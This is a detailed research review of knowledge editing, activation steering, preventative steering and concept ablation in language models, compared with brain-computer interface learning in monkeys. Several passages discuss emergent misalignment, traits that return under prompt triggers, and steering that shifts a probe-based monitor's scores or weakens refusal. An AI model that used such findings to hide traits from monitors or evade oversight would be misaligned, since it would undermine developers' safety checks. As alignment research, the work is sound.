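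The models did better with unchanged weights and a prompt that began with a sentence such as "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower would have been in Rome". On average, this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on the larger GPT-NeoX. The models could therefore work out many of the new fact's consequences when it was in the prompt. The weight edit made them repeat the fact without making it as useful for reasoning. *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical consequences the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

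### Chains of facts

The same weakness shows up in questions that combine several facts. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) edited one or more facts in chains of two to four and asked about the end of the chain. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. Each case had three versions of the question, and the model passed if it answered at least one correctly.

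Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of the questions correctly. After edits that changed the correct answers, it answered 7.4 percent correctly with ROME and 7.0 percent with MEMIT. Yet it had learned the new facts, since after the ROME edits it could recall every individual link in 84.6 percent of the chains.

One reason may be that ROME makes the tower's new value appear when the model reads the tower's name, but a question about a chain of facts often leaves out the names in the middle. A model asked about "Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower" never reads the words "Eiffel Tower", so the edited key may never arise. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-J write out its reasoning, which puts the missing names into the text, accuracy after ROME edits rose from 7.4 to 19.9 percent. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the role of position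 more directly by separating questions where the edited fact is the first step from those where it is the second, and by editing different layers.

Zhong and colleagues also tried storing the new facts outside the model. Their method, MeLLo, splits a question into steps, has the model answer each one, and checks the answer against a list of edited facts. With GPT-J it answered 38.9 percent of the questions correctly, nearly as many as the unedited model had. Accuracy fell to 14.2 percent when the list held the edits for 3,000 questions, partly because the system had to find the right fact among many.

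### More realistic tests

Even the success rate for the edited fact itself depends on how researchers measure it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama 2 7B had got wrong. The edited models answered an average of 38.5 percent correctly, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96 percent. Two weak methods pulled the average down, but ROME and MEMIT still reached only 58.5 and 55.2 percent.

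Two practices in earlier evaluations explain most of the gap. One is teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each new one, so a mistake can't lead to further mistakes. The other is cutting the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model generates past that point. An edited model asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another answer went on to contradict itself. In a controlled test on Llama 3 8B, ROME's success rate fell from 78.3 to 55.6 percent when the model had to stop by itself.

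RippleEdits and MQuAKE did not rely on these shortcuts, because the models wrote their own answers. RippleEdits was still lenient, accepting any answer that contained the right name within 20 tokens, so more realistic scoring would be unlikely to raise its low results.

Yang and colleagues found that unrelated facts mostly survived a single edit. After 1,000 edits in a row, however, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2 percent of the edited questions correctly, and their answers to unrelated questions had also broken down. Models edited with a simple fine-tuning method got 40.5 percent of the edited questions right. Making all 1,000 edits in a single batch helped MEMIT, but no batch method reached 30 percent. These were small open models, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would tolerate editing.

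### How an edit damages other facts

ROME's formula predicts that an edit will spread to overlapping keys. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly argues that unwanted ripple effects come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to those representations by training a small transformer on an artificial world whose structure they knew completely.

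The world has 2,048 numbered entities and three rings, each containing all the entities in its own random order. Each ring has eight relations, which link an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. The training text consists of walks around the rings, with facts such as one entity being two steps clockwise from another in the first ring. After training, the model recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts, depending on the ring. It could also infer facts missing from its training data, such as that A comes before B, given that B comes after A. When the researchers plotted its representations of the entities, the points formed a ring in the right order.

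They then gave an entity a false neighbour, one to four steps from the true one. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on a ring that the editor had neither edited nor tried to protect. AlphaEdit and PMET are later methods related to ROME and MEMIT.

| Distance from old to new answer | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
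| 2 steps | 67.0 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 43.4 |
| 3 steps | 76.1 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 44.3 |
| 4 steps | 77.9 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 52.7 |

The rings have unrelated orders, so none of this damage follows logically from the new fact. Nishi and colleagues attribute it to the shared geometry. The model uses the same representations for many facts, so moving one answer far from its old place deforms the ring that the others depend on. They call this representation shattering. Correcting facts the model had learned wrongly also did harm, and the average drop with ROME was about 22 points.

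To measure the deformation, they calculated the distance between every pair of entities before the edit (*D*) and after it (*D*\*), and computed

*R* = ‖*D*\* − *D*‖ / ‖*D*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *R* is zero if no distance has changed. With ROME, it was about 12 times as large for an edit of two steps as for an edit of one, and it kept rising up to four steps. Among the corrective edits, *R* explained about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy.

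For the other methods, the link between distance and deformation is weaker than the researchers suggest. With MEMIT, *R* on the unprotected ring stayed between 7.5 and 8.4 for edits of two to four steps, while the loss of accuracy grew from 52 to 70 points, so the overall deformation can't explain all of that loss. The model was tiny, with two layers and 24 activations per token for its 2,048 entities, so its facts had little room to stay separate. This may be why one edit did so much more harm than Yang and colleagues saw in language models.

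A milder version of the effect appears in Llama 3 8B, which represents the months of the year roughly as a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. For example, they changed the answer for eight months after January from September to August, July or June. The further the new answer was from the correct one, the more the ring deformed and the worse the model did on a general test of reasoning.

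### What should a model believe after an edit?

All of these tests require knowing what should follow from the new fact. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that what should follow is often undefined. After decades of work, philosophers haven't agreed on a general account of how a rational person should revise beliefs given new information.

One difficulty is that a new fact can be true in many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be from the same country, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Similarly, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't determine which currency its visitors used in 1990. They paid in francs if engineers moved the tower to Rome last year, but in lire if it has always stood there.

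The best answer also depends on what the model believed before. Suppose it considered a recent move ten times as likely as the tower having always been in Rome, and ruled out everything else. When it learns that the tower is in Rome, it should assign a probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent, to a recent move and about 9 percent to lire in 1990. A model with different background beliefs could rationally reach the opposite conclusion. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had taken such beliefs into account.

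An edit also comes without a source or surrounding conversation. A person who reads "The Space Needle is in London" might suspect a joke, a mistake or a replica, but an edit forces the statement on the model. It isn't clear whose belief changes. If a language model mainly simulates the people who wrote its training text, it may have no single set of beliefs, and an edit might affect only some of the characters it plays.

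Hase and colleagues avoided some of these problems by building a setting with known right answers. They generated sentences about people and places in which one property makes another more likely. For example, someone with a degree from a school of architecture is likely to be an architect. They trained a language model on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, so it provided the rational response to new information. When they gave both models the same new fact, the edited language model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

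### Distortion or correct consequence

For any edit, the other facts fall into three groups. Some, such as the tower's country, change in every reasonable world where the new fact is true. Others, such as the tower's height or the location of the Louvre, change in almost none. The rest, such as the currency of 1990, depend on details that the edit leaves open, so only the first two groups can show that an editor has failed.

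Some of MQuAKE's questions belong to the third group. One is based on edits that make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and put the University of Glasgow in Beijing. The benchmark counts Beijing as the correct headquarters of the creator's employer, because Watt worked at the university. But if Watt made *WALL-E*, it would be just as reasonable to conclude that he worked at Pixar, and the benchmark would mark an answer based on that conclusion wrong.

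This ambiguity can't explain the overall result, because the editing methods also failed on real changes, such as a new prime minister, where the right answer is clear. GPT-J answered 34.3 percent of those questions correctly before editing and 0.3 percent after editing with either ROME or MEMIT.

*R* has a related limitation. It rises whenever entities move relative to one another, even if two of them swap places and the ring stays perfect. If the new fact were that two months had swapped places, a model that learned it correctly would have a nonzero *R*. Geometry alone therefore can't separate distortion from correct revision. In that experiment, the loss of accuracy on rings that should not have changed is stronger evidence of distortion.

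### Editing without a reward

None of these methods uses a reward. Gradient descent finds a new value that makes one given answer more likely, and a formula then changes the weights. The model produces no answers to score, so it can't learn an unintended way to raise a score, and no further training pushes it to rebuild what the edit removed. These experiments therefore can't show how much a feature reward would change a concept. Continued training might also repair some of the damage, as it did in Fel and colleagues' small network, where the mixing between features largely disappeared.

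The problem of shared representations does carry over, because training on a reward also changes weights that serve many concepts. A penalty on harmfulness could disturb a related concept such as danger even if harmfulness still looks intact. That would change meaning in one of the four senses, a concept's relations to other concepts, which a probe for harmfulness alone wouldn't test.

An edited model can repeat a fact without using it, which is another reason for caution. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editors to moral judgements, using the phrase that describes an action in place of the subject's name. Such an edit could make a model call one action wrong without changing its verdict on similar actions or its advice to someone planning one. Anyone trying to attach value to a concept would likewise have to decide in advance which other judgements should change.

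## Steering a model along a feature

Steering usually strengthens or weakens a whole pattern of behaviour, such as flattery or honesty, while knowledge editing targets a single fact. Researchers can steer a finished model while it answers, which doesn't change its weights. They can also steer a model during fine-tuning, which affects how the weights change.

### Steering a finished model

At a chosen layer, steering replaces the activations *h* with

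*h* + *αv*,

where *v* is a concept direction and *α* sets how far to move along it. A negative *α* suppresses the concept. Once *α* returns to zero, the same prompt produces the same activations as before, because the weights never changed. The feature has the same triggers, effects and relations as it always had. At most, a steered answer that stays in the conversation can influence later answers, like any other text.

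Steering keeps a feature active regardless of the input. If someone adds a harmfulness direction while the model processes a request for a cake recipe, the later layers process the request as though it were harmful. On Dretske's and Shea's accounts, the feature then misrepresents the request but keeps its meaning, because steering does not change the history that gave it its function.

Steering also affects monitoring. It adds *α*⟨*w*, *v*⟩ to the score that a linear probe with weights *w* gives each activation at the steered layer, so a monitor with a fixed threshold might flag everything.

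### Why steering has side effects

Researchers usually compute *v* as a difference of means, which includes every average difference between the two sets of examples. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) therefore describes these vectors as entangled, with several concepts in one direction. Suppose the sycophantic answers used to compute *v* were also warmer in tone. If the first axis is sycophancy and the second is warmth, *v* might be (0.8, 0.6). Steering with *α* = −5 then removes 4 units of sycophancy and 3 units of warmth, so the model becomes less sycophantic and colder. Deleting the warmth component from *v* would fix this, but someone would first have to notice it.

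A direction with no such overlap can still do damage if *α* is large. If activations normally lie between −2 and 2 along *v*, adding 5 moves them to between 3 and 7, outside the range the later layers were trained on. Those layers also typically rescale the activations to a standard length before using them. If the original activations have a length of 10 and steering adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle to them, the total length is 14.1. After rescaling, the original activations, which carry the information about the prompt, are only 71 percent as large as they would be without steering.

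Some representations are curved, so steering in a straight line follows them poorly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" to show that the days of the week form a ring in Llama 3.1 8B. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the ring. If the ring were a perfect circle of radius 1, the line's midpoint would be only 0.22 from the centre, in a region ordinary prompts don't reach.

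Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations along curved and straight paths in 50 steps. For weekdays, the most likely answer on the curved path moved through the days in order. On the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some of their tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any answer of the right kind. They also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without intervention. Between weekdays, the total was 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to normal outputs on average.

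They then worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in a natural order. The paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, which is good evidence that the curvature affects behaviour. These concepts have known values in a known order, however, so the researchers could average the activations for each value and draw a curve through the averages. Harmfulness has no such list of values, and it is unclear how much straight-line steering distorts it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found in artificial data that the distortion grows with both the curvature and the strength of steering.

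### How well steering works

The average effect of steering can hide many failures on individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions. They varied *α* from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the change in each model's preference for the answer showing the trait. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

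Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which answer was labelled A and which B, so the letters could not have biased the average difference. Yet some traits were easier to steer when the intended answer was B, and others when it was A. A vector labelled with a trait may therefore work only when some unrelated feature of the prompt helps it.

Those models are now old, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two warning signs that researchers can check before steering. Steering is less reliable when the activation differences between paired examples point in many directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour are poorly separated.

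*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with asking for the concept in the prompt. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

Prompting scored 0.894 on average, steering with a difference of means scored 0.239, and steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. Yet the difference of means detected concepts very well, with an AUROC of 0.942, so a direction that detects a concept accurately can still be a poor way to produce it. Stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions.

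The autoencoders scored low partly because of how their features were chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using online posts that people had already tagged by topic. They kept features likely to affect the output and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights fixed. Prompting still did better, although they point out that the comparison may be unfair to steering because the models were trained to follow instructions.

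### Effects on other behaviours

AxBench measures whether steering produces the intended concept without spoiling the answer, but not whether, for example, a model steered to be more truthful also becomes more biased. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested for such side effects in nine areas of safety, using five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured the changes in every other area. They summarised those changes by taking the square root of the average squared change. If steering changes one measure by 1 point and another by 7, the result is 5.

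Reasoning changed by less than 2 percent on average, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed the larger changes in other behaviours. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep talking, were the most vulnerable, deteriorating by up to 76 percent. Removing refusal tended to make models more sycophantic. Steering against hallucination shifted models' agreement with political opinions by up to 28 percent to the left or 25 percent to the right, depending on the model.

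The researchers normally rejected any steering setting that changed the model's output too much on ordinary prompts. Without that filter, side effects often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases also reduced side effects but didn't eliminate them. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models may store more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share dimensions.

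If side effects came only from shared dimensions, the angle between two directions would predict how much steering along one affects the other. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered each model along about 50 directions and had another model score 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

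The best of several measures of similarity between directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in the side effects of steering. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

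The later layers can produce this asymmetry. Suppose the direction for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the direction for disclosing uncertainty is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Suppose also the later layers turn activations (*x*, *y*) into *x* − 1.5*y* units of thoroughness and 0.5*x* + *y* units of disclosure.

| Steering by one unit towards | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
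| Thoroughness | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | −0.6 | +1.1 |

Steering along either direction produces the intended behaviour, but only one of them also strengthens the other behaviour. This makes the earlier example of sycophancy and warmth incomplete, because the effect of an overlap between two directions depends on how later layers process it.

Ong and colleagues could predict the sign of the larger side effects with 68 to 78 percent accuracy before steering. They did this by estimating how a change at one layer carries through to a later one, then applying a probe for each behaviour there. A single pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in side effects. A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal, so a small cosine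 is not reliable evidence that the vector is safe.

Comparing angles before and after training is therefore a weak test of whether a concept's relations to other concepts have changed. A better test is to steer along one concept and measure the effect on the others.

### Adding a trait during fine-tuning

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied steering to character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and "evil". A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that don't. Developers can subtract the vector from a finished model's activations to reduce the trait. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, strengthening the trait during training so that the model shows less of it later.

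Steering during fine-tuning is meant to supply a trait so that the model doesn't learn it from the data. Suppose the strength of the trait in the model's answers is *w* + *α*, where *w* comes from the weights and *α* from steering. Before fine-tuning, *w* = 0, and the fine-tuning data show the trait at strength 2. Without steering, training raises *w* to 2. With *α* = 2, the answers already match the data, so *w* stays at 0, and the trait disappears when the developers remove the steering vector.

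*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some support for treating a trait as one added vector. The researchers fine-tuned a model on number sequences written by another model whose prompt gave it a trait. Fine-tuning gave the new model a direction that closely matched the trait's steering vector. If training would have learned roughly one vector anyway, supplying that vector could remove much of the need to learn it.

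The formula also predicts that preventative steering can overshoot. If the data don't show the trait at all, training with *α* = 2 pushes *w* down to −2 to cancel the vector. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports a similar effect in Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on ordinary medical answers. The model kept low but nonzero levels of sycophancy and hallucination without steering, but both fell to about zero with preventative steering. The method can therefore weaken a trait the model already had, as well as stop it from learning a new one.

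### What preventative steering costs

Chen and Arditi also tested whether the method interferes with learning. They fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6 to 93 percent, but it also made the model hallucinate more. They suggest that new true facts and hallucinations are much alike inside the model, since both lie outside what it learned before, so learning to state new facts may encourage hallucination.

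Subtracting the hallucination vector from the fine-tuned model brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 percent. Preventative steering achieved the same reduction with an accuracy of 79 percent. Steering the fine-tuned model also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, while preventative steering hardly changed them. Preventative steering still lost 14 points of accuracy on the new facts, which suggests that the hallucination vector includes something the model needs in order to learn unfamiliar facts.

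Good MMLU scores don't rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs. The table shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, succeeded.

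| Model | Sycophancy, no steering | Sycophancy, strength 3 | Hallucination, no steering | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering with the hallucination vector made the models much safer, and it affected refusal more than hallucination, which remained at 70 percent or more in every model. Most of the safety improvement came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96 percent. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had damaged refusal and that steering counteracted some of this damage. If so, the vector represented more than hallucination, perhaps including a general readiness to answer.

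Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. Qwen2.5 14B ended with the same HarmBench score it started with, but on another set of unsafe prompts it complied 59 percent of the time instead of 42 percent. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

Preventative steering worked well for Chen and Arditi but removed little of the hallucination for Tang and colleagues, and the reason is less clear. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true facts, while Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on data full of the trait itself, which is a harder test. If layers after the steered one can learn the trait, a vector at a single layer may not supply enough of it.

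### Projecting a concept out during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. During training, but not afterward, it removes the component of the activations along the unwanted concept's direction *v*, or along each direction if the concept has several.

Preventative steering reduces the training pressure to learn the trait. It adds a constant to *h*, so any change in *h* along *v* still reaches the later layers, and training can still use that direction. CAFT removes any change along *v*, so no gradient reaches *h* in that direction, which blocks one way of learning the trait.

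Projecting out a concept encourages a model to re-encode it if the training task rewards the concept, and Fel and colleagues found that nonlinear probes can still read the concept after a projection. But a model can sometimes learn the task without the concept. For example, it can fit examples of insecure code by learning to write insecure code, without becoming malicious in general. If the projection blocks the general change, gradient descent may teach the model only the narrow behavior. This would explain why CAFT has worked against emergent misalignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Casademunt and colleagues used it to reduce emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. The main drawback was the preparation, since each model needed its own sparse autoencoder and people to interpret its features.

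In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared both methods in nine experiments where the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the data contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. This is a demanding test because a method can't succeed just by making the model learn less.

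Preventative steering was among the best of the existing methods, while CAFT gave a worse trade-off on average. The uncertainty was large and the ranking changed between experiments, so this is weak evidence against CAFT in any particular case. The researchers' own method did best overall. It trains a small LoRA add-on to show the unwanted trait, attaches it during fine-tuning and then discards it, so it works on the same principle as preventative steering. Attaching the add-on lowered the training loss from the start, as expected if the add-on already accounts for part of the data.

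### After the steering stops

Both methods change the weights, so the feature may not go back to what it was. If sycophancy falls after preventative steering, the cause could be a change in how active the feature is or in what it does.

Suppose the strength of the trait in an answer is *s* × *u*, where *u* is the feature's activation and *s* is how strongly the later layers respond to it. Both start at 1. The trait has strength 1 in the training data, but steering adds 3 to the activation, which would raise the strength to 4. Training can correct this by lowering *u* to −2, lowering *s* to 0.25, or changing both. In every case, the trait is weaker than before once the developers remove the steering vector. If training lowered *u*, the feature is less active on every input but has the same effect when it is active. If training lowered *s*, the same inputs activate the feature as strongly as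 before, but it has a quarter of its old influence on the answer.

Only the second outcome would change the feature's causal role. Neither Chen and Arditi nor Tang and colleagues scored the feature on identical texts before and after training, or steered both versions of the model to compare the effects. They measured only behaviour, so their experiments do not show whether the feature still responds to the same inputs or causes the same behaviour.

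CAFT's effect can be predicted more definitely from the mathematics. Training a weight matrix changes its response only to activations it receives. The layer after the projection never receives anything along *v*, so full fine-tuning leaves its response to *v* unchanged. When the projection ends, the old feature should regain its influence on that layer, although later layers may have learned to treat that layer's output differently. This is less certain with LoRA, because its added matrices start with random weights that can respond to *v*. The CAFT results described above cover only behaviour, so they don't test this prediction.

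The closest available test used ordinary fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original model lowered that rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent. It also raised honesty on the MASK benchmark from 46.2 percent to between 74.6 and 79.4 percent, above the original model's 56.3 percent.

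Steering along the old honesty direction still promotes honesty after fine-tuning. This does not establish the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning left the direction unrotated, because a direction can turn a long way and the old one will still have part of its effect. Repeating the experiment on a model trained with preventative steering or CAFT would at least show whether the old direction still works there.

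Such a test might also reveal a hidden trait. In the simple formula *w* + *α*, a model trained with preventative steering still shows the trait at full strength when the vector is added back. A prompt that strongly activates the same feature might have a similar effect. Something like this happens with inoculation prompting, where trainers tell a model to show the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then remove the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles the missing instruction, and even when it says the opposite, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Preventative steering is worth testing directly for similar triggers, because prompts and vectors may generalise differently.

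Developers can also make steering permanent by editing the weights, as abliteration does. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that the original behaviour returned after fine-tuning, even though the weight edit had not been reversed. An edit that is still in place may therefore no longer control the behaviour.

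## Rewarding patterns of activity in brains

Few of the experiments on language models checked whether a feature kept its meaning after training on it. Neuroscientists can test this more directly by making a reward depend on a measured pattern of brain activity, then checking which goals or sights accompany that pattern afterwards.

### Moving a cursor with neural activity

In a brain–computer interface, electrodes record neurons, and a formula turns the recording into movement, usually of a cursor on a screen. Nobody knows exactly how activity in the motor cortex moves the arm, but researchers know the interface's formula because they wrote it. They can also change the formula to see how the animal adapts.

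In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. They recorded 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex, each roughly a neuron or a small group of neurons. These units didn't vary independently. For example, the activity of two neurons that share an input tends to rise and fall together, so one is hardly ever very active while the other is silent. About ten dimensions captured most of the shared variation, and the researchers call the space spanned by these dimensions the intrinsic manifold.

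The formula, or mapping, works in two steps. The first summarises the recording at time *t* as ten numbers, *z*ₜ. The second sets the cursor's velocity,

*v*ₜ = *Av*ₜ₋₁ + *Bz*ₜ + *c*,

where *A* smooths the movement, *B* determines how each of the ten numbers pushes the cursor, and *c* is a constant.

### Which new mappings monkeys can learn

Each day, the monkey started with a mapping it could use easily, and the researchers then switched to one of two kinds of new mapping. A within-manifold change altered *B*, so the monkey's usual patterns moved the cursor in new ways. In a press release from NICHD, a US health research institute, Sadtler compared the experiment to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand. An outside-manifold change altered the first step, so good control required the neurons to vary together in ways they normally didn't.

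The monkeys regained good control after within-manifold changes (42 sessions) but learned much less after outside-manifold changes (54 sessions). Both kinds of change disrupted control equally at first and required similar adjustments from individual neurons, so a difference in initial difficulty doesn't explain the result. When the old mapping returned, performance dipped briefly after within-manifold changes but not after outside-manifold ones, as expected if the monkeys had learned little from the latter.

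### Old patterns for new goals

Monkeys could adapt to a within-manifold change in several ways. *Learning by neural reassociation* (Golub, Sadtler and colleagues, 2018) analysed 48 experiments with three monkeys, including the two from the earlier study, to find out which one they use. The monkeys received water for reaching a target within 7.5 seconds. In one session, a monkey reached every target before the mapping changed, taking 0.88 seconds on average. Just after the change, it reached only 18 percent. It later reached every target again, but took 1.88 seconds.

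A small example shows why the monkey might stay slower. Suppose it can produce only four patterns, each with two activities. The old mapping uses the first activity as the cursor's velocity, and the new mapping uses the second. A positive velocity moves the cursor right.

| Pattern | Old mapping | New mapping |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Right, speed 2 | Right, speed 1 |
| (2, −1) | Right, speed 2 | Left, speed 1 |
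| (−2, 1) | Left, speed 2 | Right, speed 1 |
| (−2, −1) | Left, speed 2 | Left, speed 1 |

The best solution is to produce new patterns, such as (1, 2), which would restore the old speed. Golub and colleagues call this realignment. In reassociation, the monkey keeps its four patterns but uses them for different targets. For example, it now produces (−2, 1) when the target is on the right instead of the left. This restores the cursor's direction but not its speed.

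The monkeys mostly used reassociation. Golub and colleagues measured how far each pattern after learning lay from the nearest patterns before learning. Across all targets, the set of patterns had hardly changed, as reassociation predicts, whereas realignment predicts a large change. The patterns used for each single target, however, had changed considerably. The monkeys now used some patterns for a target that they had previously used for other targets, so they had not just dropped the patterns that no longer worked.

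There were also slight signs of realignment. In two of the three monkeys, control improved more in sessions where activity spread out further along the dimensions that the new mapping used. Galgali and Mante (2018) point out in *Set in one's thoughts* that the monkeys might also have produced new patterns if they had tried harder, but they think this is unlikely because the monkeys made nearly the best possible use of the patterns they had.

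### A change of use without a change of code

The monkeys learned to use different patterns for each target, but the ways their neurons varied together changed little. Their stock of patterns was like the keys on a keyboard. If someone changes which letter each key types, a typist can learn to press different keys on the same keyboard.

A probe could make this look like a change of code. In the example, a probe fitted before learning would predict the target's side from the first activity. After learning, the monkey uses (2, 1) and (−2, 1) for targets on the right, so the old probe is correct only half the time. A refitted probe uses the second activity and is always correct. The difference of means between right and left targets has turned by 90 degrees, from (4, 0) to (0, 2), although the monkey uses no new patterns. So if an old probe fails on a language model and a new one works, the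 model may still be reusing its old patterns for different inputs.

Whether the pattern (−2, 1) has changed its meaning depends on what it originally stood for. If it stood for a target on the left, it now stands for one on the right. If it stood for pushing the arm left, its meaning may not have changed, and the monkey may have learned to intend a leftward push when it wants the cursor to go right. Golub and colleagues think the inputs to the motor cortex probably changed, rather than the connections within it, which fits the second interpretation. But the monkeys' arms hardly moved during the task, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern would still have produced the same arm movement.

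### When the patterns themselves change

Under other conditions, neurons do change what they respond to. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control* (2020), a study of two monkeys, researchers chose four neurons at a time and arbitrarily assigned each to push the cursor in one direction. On average, each neuron's preferred direction, the one for which it was most active, shifted towards its assigned direction. If the monkeys had only aimed somewhere else, the other neurons should have shifted together, but this happened in only one of eight assignments. But the shifts were measured relative to joystick movements, so the neurons may have kept their old preferences for moving the arm.

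Learning can also change a neural code without visibly affecting behaviour. In *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that monkeys used different neural activity for a familiar mapping after learning a new one. The altered activity still suited the new mapping and did not make the monkeys worse at the familiar task.

It also matters whether the decoder, the program that interprets the activity, stays fixed. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (2022) studied people using an interface that read electrical signals from the scalp. The patterns the decoder had to distinguish became easier to separate when it stayed fixed, but not when the researchers constantly refitted it.

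Libon and colleagues found the reverse in language models, where refitted probes changed behaviour more than frozen ones. The difference makes sense because the person wants the decoder to succeed, and refitting it leaves them less to do, whereas the language models' training worked against the probe.

### Training people without telling them what to learn

Decoded neurofeedback applies a similar idea to people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In the first such experiment, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues trained ten people to produce the pattern of brain activity for stripes at a particular angle (*Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, 2011).

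1. The participants judged which of three angles they saw in noisy images of stripes.
2. They viewed the stripes in a scanner, and the researchers fitted a decoder to activity in V1 and V2, the first areas of the cortex to process vision.
3. For five or ten days, they tried to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" with no stripes on the screen. A green disc then showed how strongly the decoder detected the target angle. The larger the disc was on average, the larger the participant's bonus.
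4. They repeated the first test.

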